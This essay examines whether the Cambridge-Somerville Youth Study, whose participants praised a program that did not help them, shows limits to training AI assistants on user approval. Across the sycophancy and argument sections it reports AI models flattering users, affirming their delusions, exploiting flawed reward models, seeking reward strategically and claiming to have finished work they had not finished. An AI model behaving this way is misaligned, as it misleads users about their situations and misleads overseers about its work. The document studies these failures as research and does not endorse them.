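# Limits of the analogy between satisfaction with social programs and training AI on user approval

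## Programs that participants praised and that harmed them, and AI trained on approval

Researchers can judge social programs, such as counselling for teenagers or training for the unemployed, by what participants think of them or by measured outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as a conviction, a test score or the time a task took. In some programs participants spoke warmly of help that left them no better off, and in a few, researchers who compared them with similar people outside the program found signs of harm. Criminologists use the medical term "iatrogenic harm" for harm from an intervention that was meant to help.

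Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on *approval*, a favourable judgment of a response by a user or a paid rater, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses. People want *benefit* from an assistant, meaning how much better off a response leaves them than they would have been without it, whatever they think of it. The *approval-benefit gap* is the difference between how good a response seems to the person judging it and how much it benefits them. If people could praise counselling that harmed them, perhaps they can also reward an AI for responses that do them no good. Whether that worry carries over depends on what happened in the programs and on how the training works.

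### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The main precedent is a delinquency-prevention experiment in two Massachusetts cities. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, began planning it in 1935. He was appalled by how many young men returned to crime after leaving reformatories, and wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. His staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class neighbourhoods, mostly through their schools. They included similar numbers of boys whom teachers rated "average" and "difficult" so that joining the study would not brand a boy as a delinquent.

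The study's design was advanced for its time. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists rated each boy on 142 variables, from physical health to his father's occupation, and used these ratings to match similar boys in 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get the program. Wartime shortages forced the study to shrink in 1942, and when the staff dropped a boy from the program, they also dropped his partner from the control group. That left 506 boys in 253 pairs.

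Cabot called the treatment "directed friendship". Paid counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for five and a half years on average. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The control boys got nothing from the study. The program ended in December 1945.

*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1948, 96 of the 325 boys originally assigned to treatment had appeared in court, against 92 of the 325 controls. By 1956, among the 253 remaining pairs, 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, though the treated men had fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). None of these differences was statistically significant.

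Between 1975 and 1979, Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, searched for the men again and found records for 494 of the 506, who were by then in their forties and early fifties. The treated men had done worse on several outcomes and better on none. The study's official page at Northeastern University lists the significant differences: the treated men were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism and signs of mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder, to find their work unsatisfying and to have died before 35. Among men with at least one crime, the treated men were also more likely to have committed another.

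McCord counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. By that measure, 42% of the men in the treatment group and 32% in the control group had undesirable outcomes. If we treat the groups as independent samples of just under 250 men each, the 95% interval for the ten-point difference is roughly 2 to 18 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the harm could have been anything from slight to severe.

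McCord had also asked the treated men what they thought of the program. In *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, her address to the American Society of Criminology, McCord (1990) reported that two-thirds of those who answered said it had been helpful. She concluded that neither the people who gave the treatment nor those who received it were good judges of its effects. One man quoted in a Macmillan psychology textbook said that without his counsellor "I would probably be in jail". The two-thirds figure is biased because it leaves out the dead, the missing and the men who did not reply. If the program did shorten some lives, the men it hurt most had no chance to complain. Even so, the answers show little sign of the pattern McCord found in the records.

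People responded to McCord's findings with hostile phone calls and yelled at her in public about her work, according to *This researcher faced pushback*, Northeastern University's account of research in her archives.

### How well the finding of harm has held up

Some of the original evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. The repeat-crime result compares only men who had committed at least one crime. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily these subgroups, because the program may have affected who committed a crime. Welsh and colleagues also relay the criminologist Denise Gottfredson's observation that the initial differences between the groups were small but favoured the control boys on 19 of 20 variables. For instance, 78 treated boys and 58 controls had an absent father. This small initial advantage could account for part of a ten-point difference thirty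 years later.

In a 2016 conference paper, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane criticised McCord for keeping men in her analysis whose matched partners could not be traced, and announced a reanalysis of those results. When one member of a pair is missing, it is safest to drop the other too. Otherwise, the men missing from one group may differ from those missing from the other, and the groups may no longer be as comparable as the coin toss made them. The criticism clearly applies to McCord's first report, from 1978, when 26 men were missing (12 treated, 14 controls). It applies less well to her second, from 1981, when she analysed 241 intact pairs and still reported harm, according to the 2022 cohort profile. Because so few men were missing, and in similar numbers from each group, broken pairs alone probably did not create the effect.

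The promised reanalysis of offending does not seem to have appeared in print. In 2022 the research team described its work on lifetime offending as under way. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, relied on previously analysed data and still treated the midlife harm as a finding that needs explaining. Welsh favours peer influence as the explanation, as McCord did in her later years. Nearly half the treated boys went to summer camp, where they spent long unstructured hours with other boys, some of them headed for trouble, and much of the harm appeared among those who had gone. But counsellors chose which boys to send, so the camp comparison, unlike the one between treated and untreated boys, was not randomised.

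Welsh and colleagues have studied deaths among the men. By the end of 2017, 72 years after the program closed, 446 had died, 42 were alive and 18 were missing. The researchers dropped every broken pair, and in the 235 pairs that remained, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). They found no significant difference in deaths before age 40 either, and took the results to suggest that the earlier harm had not persisted.

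The data don't fully support that reading. When nearly everyone in both groups has died, a ratio of deaths has to be close to 1. Even if all 235 treated men had died, the ratio would have been only 1.12. Comparing how soon the men died is more informative. The treated men died at a rate 18% higher than the controls, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. For deaths before 40, the interval runs from about half the control group's risk to well over twice that risk. So the follow-up neither confirms lasting harm nor rules it out. It does make McCord's finding about early deaths look less secure, since that finding always rested on small numbers.

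According to the description of Northeastern University's *Between Medicine and Criminology*, a history of the study, the program did not benefit the boys and "may have even harmed" them. That seems about right, though the evidence is stronger for the lack of benefit than for the harm. No follow-up in seven decades has found a significant gain on any main outcome, while harm is probable in middle age and uncertain after that. The lack of benefit is enough to show a gap between approval and benefit, because two-thirds of the men who answered said the program had helped them, and on average it does not appear to have done so.

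### Why the men could not see it

None of this requires the men to have been foolish or merely polite. The trouble lies in what they were able to observe. Suppose $Y_1$ stands for how a man's life went with the program and $Y_0$ for how the same man's life would have gone without it. The program's benefit to him is

$$\text{benefit} = Y_1 - Y_0.$$

A participant experienced only $Y_1$, his life with the program, and had to guess at the counterfactual, his life without it. "I would probably be in jail" is such a guess. It may have been true of the man who said it, but he could not confirm it from his own experience.

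A control group shows what would have happened without the program, though only on average. According to court records from 1948, about 70% of the treated boys had never appeared in court, compared with 72% of the controls. The 70% alone would have sounded like a success, because the program had sought out difficult boys in poor neighbourhoods. A counsellor who knew only his own cases would not have seen the figure for the controls, which may be why the staff judged the program no more accurately than the boys did.

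Participants would also have had trouble noticing harm of this size. Of every hundred treated men, 42 had one of McCord's undesirable outcomes. Judging by the control group, about 32 of them would have had one anyway, and there is no way to tell which men are the other ten. A man who drank too much at forty would blame his father, his neighbourhood or the war before he thought of the friendly counsellor who once took him swimming. He had good reason to like the counsellor, because the trips and tutoring were real. His gratitude may have accurately reflected how the counsellor treated him, but it didn't measure what the program did to the rest of his life.

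### How approval training works

Evaluators of social programs collect participants' approval at the end, while AI developers use approval during training. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with a language model that can already write fluent answers and adjusts it in stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a widely copied version in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022).

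First, the developer has the model write several responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better of two or ranks the whole set. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six paired choices.

Next the developer trains a *preference model*, a second AI model that learns to predict those choices. It gives every response a single number, its score $r$, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns a pair of scores into a probability:

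$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Under this formula, the chance that a person picks response A over response B depends only on A's score minus B's. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A leads by one point, and about 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

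The third stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as. In symbols, the procedure maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the assistant's response, $\pi$ the assistant under training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. No person needs to look at the responses in this stage. The preference model stands in for the raters and extends their taste to millions of cases they never saw. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant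 on the paired choices without building a separate preference model. It is still approval training.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and no score marks a response that left the person as well off as having no answer at all. A rater who compares two responses does see an alternative, which the boys in Cambridge and Somerville never did, but that alternative is another AI response. If both responses would mislead the person who asked, the one that looks better still wins the comparison and earns a reward.

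### Whose judgment counts, and what else goes into training

Users and paid raters judge AI responses from different positions. A user who clicks thumbs-up has asked their own question, knows why they asked it, and may later find out whether the advice worked. But most users never click, and those who do usually click right away, before they have tried the advice. A paid rater follows written guidelines and compares responses side by side, often to a question somebody else asked, and will never live with the consequences. The user is closer to the boy in the program, while the rater is more like a visitor who reads two case files and says which counsellor seems better.

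AI can also be trained on rewards other than approval. For some tasks, software can check the answer by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The resulting training score is called a *verifiable reward*. Like the court records McCord used, it doesn't depend on people's approval. But a correct answer doesn't show that the person benefited, because they might have found it without help or asked the wrong question.

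*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced a method of AI feedback in which a language model, rather than a person, compares two responses according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. Its choices help train the preference model. Human approval still influences training indirectly, because people wrote the principles and the judging model learned from human writing and often from earlier human ratings. Like a human rater, that model judges the response without information about what happens to the person who acts on it.

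Developers now combine these signals. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it scores responses on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules of conduct, and on whether users like them. An April update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic, according to its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. In the final round of reinforcement learning, it used preference models for general questions only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

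Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, a long statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights they give to each signal, but approval is clearly one of several. It probably matters most where no automatic check exists, as in advice, explanation, emotional support, counselling, and much of everyday conversation.

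### The analogy as an argument

The full analogy has seven premises, and only the first is about the program in Cambridge and Somerville. That premise can rest on the program's failure to help, so doubts about how much harm it did would not refute the premise. The argument depends mostly on the later premises, so someone could accept the history entirely and still reject the conclusion.

1. People can approve of a program that gave them no benefit or that harmed them, as most of the men who answered McCord's question did.
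2. That case is no oddity. In services of this kind, approval is often a poor guide to measured outcomes.
3. Approval fails there because participants cannot observe the counterfactual and have no other good way to check what the program did to them.
4. People who judge AI responses are in the same position for a large share of what they ask: they cannot check the response, or could but do not.
5. Collecting more judgments, or collecting them faster, does not correct the error, because the people who make the judgments share it.
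6. Developers train assistants to win approval, so errors in approval shape the responses that people get, and the other training signals do not cancel those errors.
7. The approval-benefit gap that results is large enough to affect whether people are better off for using the assistant.

Approval is weak evidence that an AI assistant benefits its users. Training on approval can produce an assistant that people like but that leaves them no better off, or worse off, than they would have been without it.

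## Three views of what the program precedent says about AI

People can accept everything McCord found and still disagree about what it means for an AI assistant. They differ mostly on whether someone judging an AI response is as badly placed to judge as the men from Cambridge and Somerville were, and whether training makes that person's mistakes worse. On the *carry-over view*, the precedent applies to AI assistants in general, perhaps with more force than to counselling. On the *sceptical view*, the precedent is misleading because AI answers are far easier to check than a program that ran through a boy's childhood. On the *task-dependent view*, it applies to some requests but not others.

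Nobody seems to have published a debate about what the Cambridge-Somerville study implies for approval training. The best arguments for each view come from people writing about other subjects, most of whom don't discuss social programs.

### Who has compared AI with social programs

The people who come closest work in international development. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* draws on the experience of nonprofits that are building AI tools. It observes that engineers use "evaluation" to mean quick tests of a model against a benchmark, while development economists use it to mean slow studies such as randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the program. The Agency Fund thinks the social sector needs both.

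The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives the example of an AI app for farmers. Kenyan women who used the app were especially likely to say they would recommend it, which the Center reads as a sign of satisfaction. It treats whether the app improves anyone's life as a separate level of evaluation, which requires a defined counterfactual. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dhaliwal and Hou of J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programs, urge people who add AI to social programs to apply the lessons of decades of such trials.

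These authors do treat an AI tool as a kind of social program. But their advice is about how to evaluate a finished tool, and it would be just as sensible if no developer had ever trained a model on approval. In *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (2023), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes a similar complaint about his own field, language technology, without mentioning social programs. He points out that researchers usually calculate scores on test sets or ask people whether they like what they see, and rarely measure what happens to users once a system is in use.

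Everyone else in this dispute supplies a premise. Paul Christiano, Jason Wei and Jan Leike wrote about what AI training can and cannot do. Researchers on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, wrote about chatbots and the people who use them. None of them took the further step of drawing a conclusion about McCord's boys from their arguments.

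### The case that the precedent carries over

Like the boys, someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a job can't know what would have happened without the advice. If the next job turns out well, the advice will look good even if the person would have done the same without it. Any thumbs-up also probably came months before the new job began.

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *How do teens use AI?* cites a study of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 92.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. That is well above the two-thirds who praised Cabot's program, and it is the same kind of evidence. The advice may have helped most of these users, but young people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a few weeks later anyway. A survey without a comparison group could therefore produce a figure like this even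 if the advice had no effect.

This alone would only make approval uninformative. To argue that *training* on approval makes things worse, people who hold the carry-over view also need a premise about optimisation. The best-known version is in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human preferences. The essay's first part is titled "You get what you measure".

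Christiano asks the reader to imagine trying to get a man called Bob to vote for Alice. One could try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that will lead him to vote for Alice. Both are powerful ways to reach any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. But trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand the situation and why the advice would lead to a good outcome.

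In the essay's other examples, improving someone's reported life satisfaction is easier than helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue, but Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the difference because it can try a huge number of strategies. He also claims that institutions will make this worse because they already favour goals they can measure.

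Approval training looks a lot like the second way of winning Bob's vote, with the preference model as the prediction and reinforcement learning as the search. In this respect, AI could be worse than the precedent. Cabot's counsellors tried to help and, on average, failed, but nobody put them through millions of trials and kept the habits that boys liked best. A training process that rewards whatever raters like will also find things that raters like but that help nobody, if any exist.

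Christiano was forecasting where a whole society might end up after years of powerful optimisation, which is a much bigger claim than that today's chatbots leave people worse off. He doesn't estimate how much optimisation it takes before a measure stops tracking what it stands for. In the comments, he wrote that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that people who had fairly well-behaved AI would use it to improve AI further and to undo much of the damage done by systems that maximise clicks. But Christiano also described how approval ratings might fail to reveal a problem. Developers could train an AI to take actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and "those videos still look fine" even after things have gone badly wrong.

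The more practical argument concerns incentives. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), studied people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model. They became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred that model and trusted it more. The researchers conclude that sycophancy persists because developers optimise for immediate satisfaction and have little reason to curb behaviour that attracts users and keeps them engaged. Cabot's staff also wanted to believe in their work, but they did not risk losing customers by telling a boy something unwelcome.

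*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, describes how a model learns to confuse comforting someone with agreeing with them when raters reward affirmation. A good friend keeps the two separate. The paper cites reports of users who developed delusions while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Family members who later read the chats found that the users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence that the delusions were true.

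But a company that wants its customers to come back also has a reason to make its AI accurate. People will abandon a coding assistant that breaks their code, even if it is pleasant to use. So the incentive to please users does most of its harm where they cannot tell whether the AI is helping them or only pleasing them, and the argument again depends on how often that happens.

People tend to check answers that surprise them and accept answers that confirm what they already thought. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that this tendency alone can produce sycophancy, even when users want the truth and nobody rewards agreement for its own sake.

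A simplified version, cruder than the paper's own model, shows how. Suppose an assistant can either confirm a user's belief or contradict it. A correct answer always wins approval, and a wrong one wins approval unless the user checks it. Let $p$ be the chance that the user's belief is right, $c$ the chance that the user checks an answer that confirms it, and $s$ the chance that the user checks an answer that contradicts it. Confirming then wins approval with probability $1 - c(1-p)$, and contradicting wins it with probability $1 - sp$. So the assistant gets more approval by confirming whenever

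$$p > \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

If users check both kinds of answer equally often, the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant gets the most approval by giving whichever answer is more likely to be right. If they check 80% of the answers that contradict them and 20% of those that agree, the threshold falls to 0.2. The assistant then gets more approval by agreeing even when the user has a 70% chance of being wrong. These numbers are invented, but the bias runs in the same direction whenever users check answers that contradict them more often than answers that agree.

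The paper notes a closely related argument in economics. Canice Prendergast argued in 1993 that when a boss judges workers by subjective impressions, the workers have a reason to conform to the boss's opinions. So the carry-over view doesn't depend on anything peculiar to 1940s social work or to AI.

Trials could refute this view. The shared blind spot would hardly matter if researchers repeatedly found that the assistants people like best also improve their measured outcomes the most, including in areas such as health and relationships. It would also count heavily against the view if stronger optimisation for approval did not widen the gap between approval and benefit. There is already some experimental evidence against it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still made people's choices more accurate where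 there was a right answer.

### The case that the precedent misleads

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) bases an account of AI progress on tasks that take much longer to do than to check. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check the finished grid. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a large website, while an ordinary visitor can soon see whether the site works. Some questions in BrowseComp, a test of research skills, require a model to search hundreds of websites for one fact, yet checking a proposed answer is often quick. People can also make checking easier by first writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program, after which checking each new attempt takes almost no effort.

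From this Wei, an AI researcher, derives what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
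5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Directed friendship did badly on nearly all of these. People could agree that prison and early death were bad outcomes, but it took McCord thirty years to compare them across the two groups. Nobody could run the program ten thousand times with small changes, and one man's life was almost no evidence of whether the program worked. Cabot's staff had no way to learn from their mistakes, whereas a model that writes code can get feedback on a failure within seconds and try again.

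If Wei is right, developers can often train on a verifiable reward instead of approval, so errors in people's judgment have less effect on the responses users get. The sceptical view is strongest in these cases, because the boys' gratitude is a poor guide to a system trained without approval.

Wei was explaining how easily developers can train a model, though, and he doesn't discuss whether users benefit or can judge whether they do. He also gives exceptions, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose a new diet, such as "Eat only bison and broccoli", but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Someone who asks an assistant for a diet can't quickly check whether it works, so their position is much closer to that of the boys of Cambridge and Somerville than to that of a programmer who can run tests.

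Wei writes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized" and finds the prospect exciting. Christiano starts from almost the same premise but worries about what nobody can measure. The two positions are compatible, because AI could become superb at tasks whose results can be checked reliably while user approval keeps shaping its behaviour on the rest.

Jan Leike's argument is broader because it covers human judges as well as automatic checks. Leike, who ran alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators who could never play chess or football well can see who is winning, and shoppers who could not build a smartphone can compare two of them. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and Leike reasons that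 if those assessments were worthless, firms that skipped them would outcompete the others.

Leike's most quantitative example comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers independently, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of the time. He notes that OpenAI's paid raters agreed with one another only about 70 to 80% of the time on the much smaller job of comparing AI responses.

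These numbers support his principle less than they seem to. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would still agree on about 63% of them, because each would reject most papers. The bigger problem is that judges can agree and still be wrong. Two-thirds of the men who answered McCord agreed that the program had helped. Judges who share a blind spot will agree with one another, so measuring their agreement cannot reveal it.

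Leike knew that the principle had limits. He gives the example of nutritional supplements, whose quality buyers cannot judge without laboratory equipment, so "they can only take the supplements and see how they feel". Low-quality products often flood such markets, he says. The boys were in a similar position, since they could judge the camp only by how they felt, though Leike was writing about shopping and did not draw the comparison. He adds that work designed to fool a judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and he expected that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

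Evaluation could also be easier than generation and still be too hard for people to do well. A patient can judge a surgeon more easily than operate, but may still judge badly. The success of approval training depends on whether people, with the effort they actually make, judge well enough for their approval to track benefit.

By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic overall and had also defined the exception more precisely. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he credits much of the recent progress to the fact that people could still read and understand what models produced. But he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, even though his team had concentrated on them for much of 2025. He says the researchers don't really know why.

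People who hold the sceptical view also argue that users can judge an assistant by repeated comparison, without experts or answer keys. A boy in the program had only one childhood and one counsellor, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day can compare it hundreds of times with a search engine, a colleague, a rival product or their own unaided work. These comparisons aren't controlled trials, but together they give the user a rough idea of how ordinary tasks would go without the assistant. For example, a person who used to spend Friday afternoons on an expenses report knows whether it still takes that long.

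In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them stopped treating it as someone to talk to and used it only for practical tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces or users' choices were pushing AI towards more distorting kinds of sycophancy. Both findings count against the idea that people always reward flattery. But users who never noticed the flattery had no reason to change how they used the chatbot.

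There is also evidence in favour of user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that users' remarks in conversation helped models repair errors they had missed on their own, and that AI judges often failed to recognise the repaired answer as better. That is a good reason not to replace users with AI judges. But the study was about corrections, so it excluded positive feedback and kept complaints and requests to clarify. A complaint usually means that a user has spotted something wrong. Approval training also learns from praise, which the men in McCord's study gave plenty of.

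The sceptical view would fail if people rarely used the checks available to them, or if they kept choosing assistants that did worse on tasks they could check. Wei's argument would be much weaker here if developers found that models trained to pass tests had learned to pass them without doing the work. A few bad results in psychotherapy or dieting would not refute it, because Wei and Leike have already conceded such cases.

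### The case that it depends on the task

A user might ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula and then ask whether her sister was wrong to miss their father's birthday. She can test the formula against a sum she already knows, but she has no such test for the answer about her sister. The assistant has heard only her side, she is hurt when she asks, and the effect on the family may take years to show.

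On the task-dependent view, the precedent applies when the answer is hard to check, its effects are delayed, and the person judging it has an emotional stake in a particular answer. Directed friendship met all three conditions, while fixing a formula usually meets none. The view needs no new theory, because the exceptions that Wei and Leike allow already cover many of the cases where Christiano's argument would apply.

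Several groups of researchers divide AI use in roughly this way, though they don't refer to social programs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. They found that the risk was rare overall and concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health, and that users gave the riskier conversations more thumbs-up than usual. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, stresses in its summary that the assistant's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. Conlon and Schwardmann leave it to future research to find the boundary between settings where AI mainly informs people and settings where it mainly confirms what they already think.

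Psychotherapy offers the most direct comparison with a human service. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) lists the risks of AI therapists, drawing on research into harm in human therapy and interviews with experts. The experts explained that harm is hard to recognise because therapy often involves deliberate discomfort, so a client who leaves a session upset may be getting better or worse. Some harm also emerges only later, as the client goes over what happened. A client could therefore give a low rating to a painful session that helped and a high rating to a pleasant one that didn't. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to avoid useful discomfort. The paper compares only human and AI therapists, and doesn't cover delinquency programs or randomised trials of them.

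Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and classified sycophancy by kind of behaviour rather than by topic. They distinguish deference to the user's *position* from deference to the user as a *person*. Positions can be verifiable, such as a date or a sum, or subjective, such as a moral opinion. Deference to the person can flatter their abilities or endorse their feelings. Each kind may be open, as with outright praise, or implicit, as when a model softens a criticism or leaves out an alternative.

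This helps explain why people who study sycophancy can mean different things by the word. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem in current AI, but the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours counted. Tests also give conflicting results. SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate people in open-ended advice, ranked Gemini as the least. OpenAI said that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, yet ELEPHANT still found plenty of it when people asked for personal advice. The gap between approval and benefit may likewise be narrow for one kind of response and wide for another, even within a single model.

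Research has also concentrated on the easier cases. In the review, 44 of the 70 papers dealt with models that openly abandon a correct, checkable answer. Only 5 covered models that quietly put a user's comfort ahead of useful feedback, and 1 covered implicit flattery of a user's abilities. So researchers know least about sycophancy where a reader couldn't look up the answer, which is where the precedent would be most worrying.

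The main difficulty for the task-dependent view is that the line between tasks doesn't follow subject matter very closely. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is about health, but anyone can check the answer on the packet. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole that nobody discovers for a year. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This can mislead users who aren't emotionally involved, as long as the output is long enough to be tedious to check. That fits the idea that checking matters, but it suggests that emotional involvement is only one way for the precedent to apply.

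Harm from approval training may also spread from one kind of request to another. Developers usually train one model for every kind of request, so a habit rewarded in one can appear in others. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which models trained to seek users' approval in simple interactions went on to seek reward in more strategic ways. If that is common, approval training on personal advice could affect how a model reports its progress on a coding job. They also cite evidence on the other side from a 2025 study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which found that flattering praise and sycophantic agreement are separate inside a model and that researchers can increase or reduce one without changing the other. That separation would make the harm less likely to spread.

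This view fits the results so far better than the other two, partly because it is the easiest to adjust. Someone who waits for the data before deciding which tasks are risky can make the view fit any result. It is worth holding only if its supporters name the risky tasks in advance and approval then proves a worse guide to benefit on those tasks than on the others. If researchers found that the gap between approval and benefit was about as wide for spreadsheets as for family quarrels, this view would be wrong, and one of the other two would be right, depending on the size of the gap.

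### Where the views part

The disagreement starts with the history. People remember the Cambridge-Somerville study because its result was shocking, which also means it is likely to be unusual. If most services that people praise also help them, the study is an exception and the carry-over view loses its starting point. But if praise and measured outcomes differ in many ordinary services, those services can support the view without the study. For the task-dependent view, it matters more which services show the problem, and whether their effects are slow and hard to see.

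Much also depends on whether the people who rate AI responses check them. Wei's argument is about what people and machines *can* verify, while *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* is about what people bother to verify and how they choose it. Both could be right, in which case millions of checkable answers would go unchecked, and most of those would be answers that users found agreeable.

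AI companies collect far more feedback than Cabot's staff could, but more feedback corrects only some kinds of error. Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but if the raters share a bias, more ratings only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A reader who replied to Leike's 2026 post raised a similar worry about AI models that do research, arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may all make the same one.

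The analogy is also limited by optimisation, because users' praise changes the assistant, whereas the men's praise came too late to change how the counsellors behaved. Christiano's argument implies that small errors in approval will grow as the assistant is trained on it. Sceptics reply that developers mix approval with other signals and can reverse a bad update, as OpenAI did in 2025 with one that made its model flatter users. That reply works best for errors that are easy to notice. Users complained about the flattery, but they might not have complained about a model that gave slightly worse advice in a pleasant tone.

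Trials that record both approval and measured outcomes could settle much of this, and early results are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice made people more accurate. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a British trial in which 75% of participants said they followed the assistant's advice, but it did not improve their well-being. The first result includes questions with a right answer, while the second concerns health, careers and relationships. This difference fits the task-dependent view, though it comes from only two trials.

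Finally, the three camps may agree on the size of the gap but disagree about whether it matters, because they compare the assistant with different alternatives. A proponent of the sceptical view may compare an approval-trained assistant with no assistant, and find that most users are better off with it even if some of its answers flatter them. A proponent of the carry-over view may accept that, but compare the assistant with one that the same company could have trained with less weight on user approval.

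## How often satisfaction and measured outcomes disagree in human services

Most crime prevention programs do no detectable harm, but most do no detectable good either. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) counted the results of 574 evaluations from 15 systematic reviews by the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network. The programs ranged from parent training to boot camps. Each evaluation compared people in a program with people outside it, and the evaluations produced 645 estimates of an effect on crime.

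Welsh and Rocque called an effect harmful if people in the program did worse on a crime outcome than the comparison group and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 645 effects, 22 (3.4%) were harmful, 232 (36%) were significant improvements, and 391 (61%) showed no significant difference.

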